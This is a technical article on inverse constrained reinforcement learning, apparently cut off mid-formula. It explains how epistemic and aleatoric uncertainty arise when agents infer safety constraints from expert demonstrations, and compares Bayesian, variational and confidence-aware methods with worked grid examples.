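# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in constraints inferred from demonstrations

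## Inferring a constraint, and two reasons to be unsure of it

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, but many tasks also have limits that the reward leaves out. A delivery robot should be quick, but it should also keep off the flower beds, which its designers may never have specified. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) methods infer such limits from the behaviour of an expert who already respects them. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem its name and illustrates it with two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal, and an agent trained in a simulator takes it. In the real world a lion sits on that bridge, so the expert takes the upper one. Because the simulator doesn't include the lion, the expert seems to give up reward for no reason, and from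 that the learner can conclude that something rules out the lower bridge.

The conclusion may be uncertain for two reasons. The learner may have seen too few crossings to know whether the bridge is really off limits. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more evidence would reduce it, so the learner should look for more data. The learner may also know the rule but not how a crossing will turn out, because the planks are slippery or the expert is sometimes careless. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which more crossings would not remove, so the learner should leave a safety margin.

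### Constrained decision processes

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state *s*, takes an action *a*, receives a reward *r(s,a)* and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on *s* and *a*. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions that results. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a cost *c(s,a)*, a non-negative number that measures how far an action breaks the constraint, and a budget ε. The agent looks for the policy that earns the most reward on average while its average accumulated cost stays within the budget:

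$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \varepsilon$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less.

When ε = 0, the constraint is hard, and the policy may never enter a state or take an action that carries a cost, such as hitting a pedestrian. When ε is above zero, the constraint is soft, like a monthly fuel allowance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) notes that a soft constraint lets an agent visit even very costly states, as long as it does so rarely enough to keep the average cost under the budget.

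In the example used from here on, an expert crosses a grid from a start to a goal and loses a little reward with every step, so shorter routes are better. The short route runs through a cell, X, and a detour around X takes a few more steps. X may or may not be forbidden, and the learner has only a handful of recorded trips to learn from. Steps also occasionally slip and land the traveller in a neighbouring cell, so a trip can end up in X without anyone having chosen to go there. The learner has to decide whether X is forbidden and how close to X it can safely walk. Slips also complicate hard constraints, because if every route to the goal passes beside X, no policy can guarantee that the traveller never lands in it.

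### The ICRL loop

An ICRL algorithm does not see the cost. It begins with a guess and improves it in rounds:

1. Train a policy to maximise reward under the current constraint. If the current constraint forbids nothing, that policy walks straight through X.
2. Run the policy, collect its trajectories (the *nominal* trajectories) and set them beside the expert's.
3. Raise the cost of the states and actions that turn up in the nominal trajectories but not in the expert's.
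4. Train the policy again under the new cost, and repeat until the two sets of trajectories match.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this on a grid. The first policy takes the direct path, and the learner marks part of that path as infeasible. The next policy goes around that part, and the learner marks part of the new path too. This repeats until the policy reproduces the expert's path. Step 3 amounts to training a classifier. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) makes this explicit by choosing the cost function that maximizes the difference between the accumulated costs of the learner's policy and the expert.

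In continuous settings nobody can list the forbidden states one by one, so Anwar and colleagues train a neural network to learn the constraint. Its output is the feasibility function φ(*s,a*), the learned probability that taking action *a* in state *s* is permitted, and the learned cost is 1 − φ(*s,a*). Because φ lies strictly between 0 and 1, every action has a positive cost, and no policy could meet a budget of exactly zero. Anwar and colleagues therefore train the policy with a very small positive budget, even though they set out to learn hard constraints.

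### The likelihood behind the loop

The rule for updating φ comes from a probability model of the expert. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took over the maximum-entropy model from earlier work on inferring rewards. In that model the expert follows a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so good trajectories are common and poor ones rare. A constraint deletes the trajectories that break it. For *N* demonstrations, with φ(τ) standing for the product of φ(*s,a*) along the trajectory, the likelihood is

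$$p(\mathcal{D}\mid\varphi)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\exp\big(r(\tau_i)\big)\,\varphi(\tau_i)}{Z(\varphi)},\qquad Z(\varphi)=\int \exp\big(r(\tau)\big)\,\varphi(\tau)\,d\tau$$

The normalising constant *Z* sums over every trajectory the constraint allows. The rewards of the demonstrations are fixed, so a constraint raises the likelihood by shrinking *Z*. To do this, it must exclude high-reward trajectories that the expert did not take while still allowing the ones the expert took.

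Liu and colleagues describe a problem with two routes, where the shorter has a reward of 10, the longer has a reward of 9, and the expert always takes the longer. With no constraint, the model assigns the longer route a probability of e⁹/(e⁹ + e¹⁰), or about 0.27, so five such trips in a row have a probability of about 0.0014. If a constraint blocks the shorter route, the five trips have a probability of 1. The observed trips are therefore about 700 times more likely with the constraint than without it.

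For a network with parameters ω, the gradient of the average log-likelihood is

$$\nabla_{\omega}\,\tfrac{1}{N}\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid\varphi_\omega)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_{\omega}\log\varphi_\omega(\tau_i)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat\tau\sim\pi_\varphi}\big[\nabla_{\omega}\log\varphi_\omega(\hat\tau)\big]$$

The sum over demonstrations pushes φ up where the expert goes, and the expectation, which enters with a minus sign, pushes φ down where the learner goes. The two terms cancel where both go equally often, and once the learner's behaviour matches the expert's, the gradient is zero and the updates stop, as Xu and Liu (2024) note in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The expectation comes from differentiating log *Z*, which produces the factor exp(*r*)φ/*Z*. This factor is the probability of a trajectory under π_φ, the maximum-entropy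 policy for the current constraint, so the learner can estimate the expectation by running that policy and averaging. Each round therefore needs a freshly trained policy or, to save time, an older one with a correction.

Without further limits, this procedure forbids too much. Scobee and Sastry observe that if any set of states and actions may count as the constraint, the most likely one forbids everything absent from the demonstrations. They therefore add one simple constraint at a time and stop when the next one barely improves the fit. Anwar and colleagues instead add a penalty that pulls φ towards 1. They also show that a needlessly broad constraint can reduce reward. They learned a constraint from a simulated four-legged robot and transferred it to two other robots, which reached expert-level reward. With constraints from two rival methods, the same robots committed no violations but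 earned less reward than agents trained with no constraint, a problem that counting violations alone would not have revealed.

In deriving the likelihood, Scobee and Sastry also assume that an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state, and that every demonstration respects the constraint. Their constraints are all-or-nothing, so a single recorded trip through X gives "X is forbidden" a likelihood of zero, even if the expert entered X by accident. The model gives some probability to routes with lower reward, but none to routes that violate the constraint. Later methods based on causal entropy score the expert's choices separately from the randomness in the dynamics.

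### Why the reward is usually known

Suppose the expert always walks round X. X may be forbidden, or it may be allowed but have a low reward. Many pairs of reward and constraint produce the same behaviour, and we cannot tell which is right from demonstrations alone. ICRL methods therefore usually take the reward as given and attribute whatever it doesn't explain to the constraint. Anwar and colleagues defend this because the main task is often easy to write down, while the list of things to avoid is not. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) still makes this assumption, with observable rewards and hidden costs. However, any mistake in the stated reward will then show up as a spurious constraint.

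A constraint against entering X can generalise differently from a learned penalty added to the reward, even when both reproduce the expert's choice. In the two-route problem, a penalty of 1.5 lowers the shorter route's reward to 8.5, below the longer route's 9, so the agent takes the longer route, as the expert did. If the longer route earns only 8 in a new environment, the agent with the penalty takes the shorter route for 8.5, while the agent with the constraint still avoids it. The constraint generalises better if the expert was avoiding a lion.

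Even with the reward fixed, demonstrations may not determine the constraint. Liu and colleagues show three different forbidden regions that are all consistent with the same demonstrations, and only one of them accounts for the expert's extra steps. The usual tie-breaker is to prefer the smallest constraint that explains the data. This is reasonable, but the expert may well be obeying rules that did not affect the demonstrations. In Scobee and Sastry's grid experiment, the true constraints included a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The method never found it, because an agent heading for that goal would not have made the move anyway.

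### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more or better-chosen data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the dynamics, the costs or the demonstrator, and it remains once the model is known. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the Swahili word *kichwa*. Someone who knows no Swahili might give even odds on whether the coin will land heads or tails and on whether the word means "head" or "tail", but they could look up only the word.

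A single probability cannot distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a learner with no idea how a coin is biased and a learner certain that the coin is fair both predict heads with probability one half. Similarly, a φ value of 0.5 at X may mean that the learner has no evidence about X, or that it has plenty and experts enter X about as often as they avoid it. To distinguish these cases, the learner needs more than one number, such as a posterior over constraints, which is a probability distribution over the possible rules after seeing the demonstrations.

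The definition says "better-chosen" because epistemic uncertainty can persist when the learner only collects more data of the same kind. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this, contrary to the common textbook claim that epistemic uncertainty is whatever disappears with enough data. In Young's construction, a hidden bit decides the label in one region, but all the training data come from another region, where labels are coin flips unrelated to the bit. The learner's uncertainty about the bit stays at its maximum however much of this data it collects, but one observation from the first region removes it. Similarly, if every recorded trip on the grid starts somewhere that puts X well out of the way, a thousand trips reveal next to nothing about X. A few trips from a start where crossing X would save ten steps reveal far more.

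Here is where each kind enters constraint inference, with cell X as the illustration:

| Source | Kind | At cell X |
|---|---|---|
| Few demonstrations | Epistemic | Three trips by the detour fit a forbidden X, but also an expert who simply happened to go round |
| Unvisited states | Epistemic | Neither expert nor learner has entered the cells beyond X, so φ there is a guess |
| Unknown dynamics | Epistemic | The learner has seen too few steps to know how often one slips |
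| Random transitions | Aleatoric | The learner knows the slip rate exactly, and the next step may still land in X |
| Random costs | Aleatoric | Entering X does damage on some visits and none on others |
| Demonstrator noise | Aleatoric | The expert takes a worse route on a whim, fumbles a step, or the log records the wrong cell |

Slipping appears twice in the table because the learner can find out how often steps slip, but whether the next step slips is a matter of chance. Scobee and Sastry found that the share of inferred constraints that were false fell as they supplied more demonstrations. When they applied the method to 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on a floor, it found the obstacle but also wrongly marked three other cells as constraints.

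Xu and Liu associate aleatoric uncertainty with policy training and epistemic uncertainty with the constraint update. Random transitions disturb policy training, and the policy may violate a constraint it is being trained to satisfy. Missing knowledge disturbs the constraint update because a policy that is still exploring keeps producing trajectories unlike any in the cost model's training data. The division is useful but not strict, since a random slip in a demonstration also distorts the inferred constraint.

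### The label depends on the model

Suppose the robot slips on about one step in twenty, apparently at random. To a learner that sees only the robot's position, this uncertainty is aleatoric. If the learner also had readings from a damp-floor sensor, it might find that the robot slips only on wet tiles. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the general point with two overlapping classes of data points that separate cleanly once the learner measures a second feature. However, *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, notes that measuring more features per example reduces aleatoric uncertainty but can increase epistemic uncertainty. In the robot's case, the learner needs more data to learn how dampness affects slipping.

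A model that is too simple causes the same confusion. If the real rule forbids crossing X at speed but the constraint model uses only position, careful experts will cross X on some trips and avoid it on others, and the model can only represent the difference as noise. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, report that researchers disagree about what to call such leftover error. Some call it aleatoric because no amount of data removes it while the type of model stays fixed, and others disagree because a better type of model would remove it. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), writing for engineers in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, and aleatory (their word for aleatoric) if not. The labels therefore make sense only relative to a stated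 model, which for ICRL must specify what the learner can observe and what kinds of constraint it considers.

### Measuring bad luck

The budget in the constrained decision process limits the *average* accumulated cost, so a policy can stay within it and still occasionally incur a very high cost. The common alternative is to limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Suppose a policy incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, but its worst-10% average is 100. For a second policy that incurs a cost of 10 in every episode, both averages are 10. Both policies satisfy a budget of 10 on the mean, but only the second satisfies a budget of 10 on the worst-10% average.

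For an accumulated cost *Z* (here a random quantity, not the normalising constant above), *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) gives the definition as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(Z)=\min_{w}\Big\{w+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-w,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

At α = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As α shrinks towards zero, it approaches the worst possible cost, so a smaller α means more aversion to risk. For the uneven policy, α = 0.2 gives 50, because the worst twenty episodes are ten at 100 and ten at zero. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) divides by 1 − α instead, so there α = 0.9 gives the average of the worst 10%.

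Xu and Liu put CVaR into the constraint because human experts are often risk-averse. A learner that considers only the mean cost may walk right beside X where the expert stays well away, and it will never quite reproduce the demonstrations. To compute CVaR, which is a tail average, the learner needs the whole distribution of future cost, which a distributional cost critic supplies. That distribution still depends on the learned cost function. If the learner has wrongly inferred that entering X has no cost, slips into X add nothing to the tail, however small α is.

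## The view that the main uncertainty is about the constraint

The expert's five trips by the detour are about 700 times as likely under a ban on cell X, which blocks the short route, as under no rule. Suppose the rule might instead forbid both X and a second cell, Y, that lies on neither route. Forbidding Y blocks neither route, so the five trips are exactly as likely under this rule as under a ban on X alone. A learner that starts by giving the three possibilities equal probability ends up more than 99.9% sure that X is forbidden but only about 50% sure that Y is, and a hundred more trips by the detour would leave the probability for Y at about 50%.

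Cells like Y are the best argument for treating the constraint as the main unknown. A maximum-likelihood method has to return one rule, and with the usual preference for the smallest constraint, it marks Y as permitted, just like a cell that the expert crossed on every trip. Scobee and Sastry start from Bayes' rule. If all constraints are equally likely beforehand, the probability of each one after the demonstrations is proportional to its likelihood. They then keep only the most likely constraint, which discards the information that Y may or may not be permitted.

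A continuous space has infinitely many such cells. In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) therefore keep a belief over a potentially infinite set of constraints that fit the demonstrations. Their planner trades off performance against satisfying the possible constraints, and it replans as the robot gathers data. It was safer and more efficient than the baselines on a robot arm and a quadrotor. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Li and Liu (2024) likewise define a feasible set of constraints and design exploration strategies that reduce the error in the estimated cost.

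A small experiment in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how the spread of a posterior can change behaviour, although it concerns unknown rewards rather than constraints. The learner sees one demonstration on a grid with a single tile of unknown reward. If it plans on the posterior mean, going through the tile is worth 8.0 and going round is worth 5.2, so it goes through. If it plans on the mean minus two standard deviations, going through is worth only 2.7, so it goes round.

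A posterior can also guide the search for more evidence. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) samples possible constraints from its posterior and uses them to request informative demonstrations. On our grid, a sensible request would be a trip whose shortest route runs through Y.

### A posterior over sets of forbidden states

Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, apply Bayes' rule most directly. Their method, Bayesian ICRL, treats the unknown as a set *C* of forbidden states, together with the size of the penalty for entering them. As the survey by Liu and colleagues presents it, the likelihood of a demonstration under a candidate set is

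$$p(\tau\mid C)\;\propto\;\prod_{t}\frac{\exp\big(Q_C(s_t,a_t)\big)}{\exp\big(V_C(s_t)\big)}$$

Here *Q_C*(*s,a*) is the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and then continuing sensibly under the rule *C*, and *V_C*(*s*) combines the values of all the actions available in *s*. Each ratio is the probability that a mostly rational expert picks that action. The product scores each of the expert's choices separately, so the method can also learn from partial trajectories and isolated state-action pairs.

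A grid of 7 by 7 cells has 2⁴⁹ possible forbidden sets, or about 560 trillion, so the learner samples them. It proposes a candidate set, solves the planning problem under that set, computes the likelihood of the demonstrations, and keeps or rejects the candidate by a rule that makes probable sets turn up more often. X is either forbidden or not in each sample, and the share of samples in which it is forbidden estimates the probability that X is forbidden.

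Because each sample is a whole set, the posterior also preserves dependencies between cells. Suppose the short route runs through two cells in a row. The expert's detour is good evidence that at least one of them is forbidden, but the rule could forbid the first, the second, or both. If these three rules are equally likely, each cell is forbidden with probability two thirds. A learner that stored only those two probabilities and treated the cells as independent would give the short route a one-in-nine chance of being permitted, even though none of the three rules permits it.

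The drawback is the amount of computation, since the planning problem must be solved separately for each candidate. Papadimitriou and colleagues also propose a hierarchical version that infers constraints in separate parts of the space and then combines them. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe the extension to continuous spaces as an open problem.

### A Beta distribution at each state and action

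Variational ICRL drops the posterior over whole sets to handle continuous spaces. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a single estimate of the constraint may be inaccurate, so they replace the number φ(*s,a*) with a distribution over its possible values. They use a Beta distribution, which covers the interval from 0 to 1. A neural network takes a state and action and outputs the distribution's two parameters, α and β (this α is unrelated to the tail fraction in CVaR). The learner can then draw a value of φ and use 1 − φ as the cost.

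The mean of a Beta distribution is α/(α + β), and the distribution narrows as the parameters grow. With whole numbers, α − 1 and β − 1 act like counts of observations for and against. Beta(1,1) corresponds to no observations and spreads its probability evenly between 0 and 1, so it represents ignorance about X. Beta(50,50) corresponds to 49 observations on each side and keeps φ close to one half, so it represents a well-supported intermediate value. Both have a mean of 0.5, but their 10% quantiles (the values that φ falls below with 10% probability) are 0.10 and about 0.44.

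Liu, Luo and colleagues compared variational ICRL with the single-estimate method of Anwar and colleagues on five simulated robots and two motorway-driving tasks. Variational ICRL had the lower violation rate in six of the seven tasks. In a task where a two-legged robot earns more by running backwards into a forbidden region, the violation rate fell from 40% to 0% and the reward earned without violations rose from about 3,020 to 3,810. In a swimming task, the violation rate fell only from 88% to 59%.

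They attribute the improvement to the agent having to satisfy all the sampled constraints, which makes it cautious. If the budget applies to the average cost, this explanation is incomplete. Averaged over many draws, Beta(1,1) and Beta(50,50) both give X a cost of 0.5, so both lead to the same policy. Some of the gain may instead come from the training objective, which penalises Beta distributions that differ from a chosen prior and may therefore produce a better mean.

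### Acting on a low quantile

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also objects to planning on the mean, because the mean need not change as evidence accumulates. The user instead picks a confidence level, and the learner plans on a low quantile of the Beta distribution. At 90% confidence it uses the 10% quantile, so the true φ is at least that high with 90% probability if the Beta distribution is right. In the example above, ignorance about X now gives a cost of 0.90, while the well-supported intermediate value gives about 0.56. More evidence raises the quantile towards the mean, which loosens the constraint.

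Their Beta distribution applies to a whole trajectory. The network compares the trajectory with each demonstration in turn and outputs two numbers between 0 and 1, which act as fractional counts for "feasible" and "infeasible". Adding these up over the demonstrations gives the distribution's two parameters, which therefore tend to grow with the size of the dataset. During training, the quantile also replaces φ in the likelihood.

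The authors varied the number of demonstrations on a simulated two-legged walker that must not move too far backwards, with the confidence level fixed at 80%:

- With 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations, the violation rate eventually fell below 20% each time.
- Reward rose with each increase, because the learner could infer a less restrictive constraint.
- In tests with up to 20,000 demonstrations, performance was only slightly better than with 300.

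They then kept 150 demonstrations and set the confidence level to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Each increase lowered both the violation rate and the reward. Across their tasks, 70% to 80% gave the best balance between the two. A user can therefore fix the confidence level and a minimum reward, and collect demonstrations until the policy reaches that reward. On the walker, raising the required reward from 1,000 to 2,000 increased the number of demonstrations needed.

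The method missed its targets on a task that involves balancing a pole on a cart, where the cart earns more reward as it moves towards the forbidden side. At 70% confidence, the violation rate stayed above 30%, and at 80% confidence it remained high even with 300 demonstrations.

The violation rates are also an indirect test of the confidence level. Confidence of 80% is supposed to mean that the inferred constraint is at least as strict as the true one in 80% of cases, whereas a violation rate of 20% means that the policy breaks the true constraint in one trajectory out of five. The two need not match, because a constraint that is slightly too loose might lead to violations in every trajectory, or in none if the policy never uses the extra room. A direct test would infer constraints from many separate sets of demonstrations and count how often the result was at least as strict as the true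 constraint.

### What an intermediate value means when the rule is yes or no

If X is either forbidden or permitted, the true φ is 0 or 1, so a well-supported value of 0.5 must describe something other than the rule. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues offer one reading, in which φ is the fraction of people who would judge a trajectory safe. For a tight lane change on a motorway, that fraction could well be one half, and Beta(50,50) would then be a good estimate of it. Under this reading, more demonstrations improve the learner's estimate of how divided people are but don't reduce the disagreement.

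On the grid, the rule is all-or-nothing, so a Beta(50,50) at X more likely means that the records conflict, either because of slips or because the model leaves out something like speed. More trips of the same kind would narrow the distribution around 0.5 without helping the learner identify the rule.

Beta(1,1) doesn't quite fit a yes-or-no rule either. It gives an 80% probability to values of φ between 0.1 and 0.9, none of which is possible. Someone who has no idea whether X is forbidden should put half the probability at exactly 0 and half at exactly 1. To see how much this matters, let *y* be 1 if entering X turns out to be acceptable on a given occasion and 0 if not, with φ as the chance that *y* = 1. The variance of *y* then splits into two parts:

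$$\mathrm{Var}(y)=\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(1-\varphi)\big]+\mathrm{Var}(\varphi)$$

The first part is the chance that would remain if the learner knew φ exactly, and the second comes from not knowing φ. All three distributions have a mean of 0.5 and a total variance of 0.25, but they divide it very differently:

| Distribution of φ at X | 10% quantile | Share from chance | Share from not knowing φ |
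|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 0.10 | 67% | 33% |
| Beta(50,50) | 0.44 | 99% | 1% |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

So even under the Beta distribution meant to express ignorance, two thirds of the variance is due to chance. A Beta distribution can get closer to the last row if both parameters are well below 1, which concentrates the probability near 0 and 1. Bayesian ICRL matches the last row without this adjustment, because each sampled set either contains X or doesn't.

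With a yes-or-no rule, the quantile method also reduces to a threshold. At 90% confidence, the learner may treat X as permitted only if X is at least 90% likely to be permitted.

### Does the spread widen where there are no data?

This view provides its promised benefits only if the learner is least certain where it has the least evidence. An exact Bayesian posterior has this property. If a cell has no bearing on the demonstrations, they are equally likely whether or not the cell is forbidden, so its probability of being forbidden stays at its prior value, as it did for Y.

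Variational ICRL has no such guarantee. It trains one network to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid\varphi)\big]-\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\varphi\mid s,a)\,\|\,p(\varphi)\big)$$

where *q* is the Beta distribution that the network outputs, *p*(φ) is the prior, and KL measures how far the one is from the other. The sum covers only the state-action pairs in the data. The objective therefore pulls the network towards the prior where there are data and leaves it free where there are none, which is close to the reverse of what we want. If the network has learned a narrow Beta(1,50) around X, it may output much the same for the unexplored cells behind X, as though it had evidence about them.

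The same sum creates a problem when data accumulate. If we copy every demonstration, the log-likelihood doubles. The penalty doubles too if the sum counts a pair each time it appears, as it would when training on small batches. The best Beta distributions then stay the same. In an exact posterior, the prior counts only once, so twice the evidence would narrow the distribution. The spread in variational ICRL can therefore reflect the balance between the likelihood and the penalty more than the amount of evidence.

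Confidence-aware ICRL addresses this second problem because each demonstration adds to the counts. But those additions must be close to zero when a demonstration is irrelevant to the trajectory being evaluated, and nothing in the architecture requires that. For example, a thousand demonstrated trips might all start far from X and never come near it. If the network still adds 0.05 to both the "feasible" and "infeasible" counts for each of them when it evaluates a trip through X, each count reaches about 50. The result is roughly the narrow distribution from the earlier example.

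Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues checked how well the predicted probabilities matched the truth, using 250 feasible and 250 infeasible trajectories. Their method had a lower calibration error than variational ICRL on four of the five robots and a similar one on the pole-balancing task. This is encouraging, but the test averages over all trajectories, so it could miss an overconfident network that does well on trajectories resembling the demonstrations and badly on the rest. A more informative test would compare the width of the Beta distribution near the demonstrations with its width far from them.

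Some models are built so that uncertainty about the constraint grows away from the data. *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2021) represents the constraint with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which nearby points have similar values. With the usual similarity measures, the process's uncertainty returns to the prior level far from the data. The planner uses that uncertainty to find trajectories that satisfy the unknown constraint with a chosen probability.

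The drawback of admitting this uncertainty is that behavior in unexplored territory then depends on the prior. If each unvisited cell is independently forbidden with probability one half, a route through three of them has a one-in-eight chance of being permitted. If the prior probability is only 5%, the chance rises to about 86%, but a planner that requires 90% confidence still rejects the route. The learner can end up avoiding nearly everything the expert didn't visit, which is the same overbroad constraint that maximum likelihood produces without extra limits. The 7-by-7 grid tests of Liu, Luo and colleagues also suggest this risk. In most settings the inferred constraints were larger than the true ones, including those from variational ICRL, even though its prior is meant to keep them small.

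### Random dynamics in the likelihood

These posteriors can account for chance through their likelihoods. This answers the objection that they describe only what the learner doesn't know about the rule, when the expert and the learner may also slip. In Bayesian ICRL, *Q_C* averages over the states that an action might lead to. The probability of each slip is the same under every candidate rule, so it cancels when the learner compares them. A demonstration that ends up in X by accident therefore counts against a ban on X only to the extent that the expert's chosen action was a poor one under that ban. Liu and colleagues note that variational ICRL can also use a causal-entropy likelihood of this kind.

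I think the reply succeeds for inference if the likelihood correctly describes the source of the randomness. The reply doesn't cover every kind of demonstrator noise. When Liu, Luo and colleagues inserted random actions so that some demonstrations broke the true constraint, the single-estimate method was the most robust, ahead of variational ICRL, but even its performance dropped sharply once 80% of the demonstrations contained violations. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues list the assumption that experts are infallible as a limitation of their method.

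The posterior in this reply also leaves out the learner's own slips. Suppose the learner is certain that X is forbidden, so it has no epistemic uncertainty left about X. If it walks three steps beside X, slips on one step in twenty, and falls towards X in one slip out of four, it will still land in X on nearly 4% of such walks. More evidence about the constraint would not change that figure.

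## The view that chance must be modelled in the dynamics and the demonstrator

The expert sometimes slips too, so the demonstrations contain accidents. Suppose the learner knows how often this happens. If X is forbidden, the expert slips into it on 5% of trips. If X is allowed, the expert goes through it on 80% of trips and takes the detour on the rest. The learner sees ten trips, nine by the detour and one through X.

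Each detour is 0.95/0.2 = 4.75 times as likely if X is forbidden, and the one visit is 0.8/0.05 = 16 times as likely if X is allowed. Together they give

$$\frac{p(\text{trips}\mid X\text{ forbidden})}{p(\text{trips}\mid X\text{ allowed})}=\frac{0.05\times 0.95^{9}}{0.8\times 0.2^{9}}\approx 77{,}000$$

If the two rules were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now about 77,000 to 1 that X is forbidden. A learner whose model doesn't allow for slips concludes from the one visit that X is certainly allowed, and no number of further detours would change its answer.

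The best argument for modelling chance is that more demonstrations can make a learner with a wrong account of them more confident in a wrong answer, although they help a learner that has just seen too few. This can happen even if the learner allows for slips but underestimates their rate. Suppose the expert would use X on only 20% of trips if it were allowed, and the learner assumes a rate of slips into X of 0.1% of trips when the true rate is 5%. After 100 trips with five visits to X, the learner's odds are about 220 to 1 that X is allowed. After 200 trips with ten visits, they are about 48,000 to 1. With the correct slip rate, the first 100 trips alone give odds of about 12,000 to 1 that X is forbidden. Such errors are probably common, since *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the standard models of demonstrators as wrong in most applications.

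Noise also slows learning when the model is right. If the expert would use an allowed X on 80% of trips, ten detours in a row give odds of about 5.8 million to 1 that X is forbidden. If the expert would use it on only 20%, the same ten detours give (0.95/0.8)¹⁰, or about 5.6 to 1, and the learner needs 66 detours in a row to reach 77,000 to 1. A method that returns only the most likely rule would not show this difference, so a posterior over constraints is still useful with a good model of chance.

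### Causal entropy

The maximum-entropy model from the first section gives each trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. When transitions are random, the trajectory also depends on chance, and multiplying by the transition probabilities does not correctly account for this. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows why with an example. An agent can take a long, safe path to a goal worth 1, or try a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The shortcut is worth −49.5 on average, so no sensible expert takes it.

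Without discounting, the repaired formula gives the three possible trajectories these weights:

- The safe path gets *e*¹, or about 2.72.
- The lucky shortcut gets ½ × *e*¹, or about 1.36.
- The unlucky shortcut gets ½ × *e*⁻¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero.

After normalising, the model predicts that the expert takes the shortcut on a third of trips and that it works every time. No policy can guarantee this, because the expert chooses whether to try the shortcut but not whether it works. Gleave and Toyer point out that a trajectory containing a transition of probability ε can never be more likely than ε, but under this formula its probability can approach 1 if the reward is high enough.

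The learner then infers a constraint that does not exist. Ten trips along the safe path have a probability of (2/3)¹⁰ under this model and a probability of 1 if a constraint blocks the shortcut. The learner therefore favours a constraint by about 58 to 1, although the expert avoids the shortcut only because it is a bad gamble.

The fault lies in which randomness the model maximises. Entropy measures how unpredictable something is, and the maximum-entropy principle picks the most unpredictable behaviour that fits the data, so as to assume nothing further. The entropy of a whole trajectory has two parts:

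$$\underbrace{\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}H(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})}_{\text{randomness of the world}}\;+\;\underbrace{\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}H(a_t\mid s_t)}_{\text{causal entropy}}$$

Maximising the total entropy rewards the modelled expert for choosing actions with uncertain outcomes. The usual remedy is to maximise only the causal entropy, which measures the randomness of the expert's choices. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains that "causal" means each action depends only on past states, not on later outcomes. The resulting model scores each choice by its average consequences and gives the likelihood that Bayesian ICRL uses. In the shortcut example, it compares −49.5 with 1 and predicts the safe path almost every time, so ten safe trips are no evidence for a ban. When transitions are deterministic, the first part of the sum is zero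 and the two principles agree. Scobee and Sastry proposed using causal entropy to extend their method to random transitions.

### A threshold on the chance of entering a forbidden state

Causal entropy corrects the model of the expert's choices, but the rule itself also has to change, because a ban on ever entering X makes no sense if every route carries some risk. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, therefore apply the rule to actions. An action *a* in state *s* is allowed if, for every forbidden state *x*,

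$$P(s_{t+1}=x\mid s_t=s,\,a_t=a)\;\le\;\psi(x)$$

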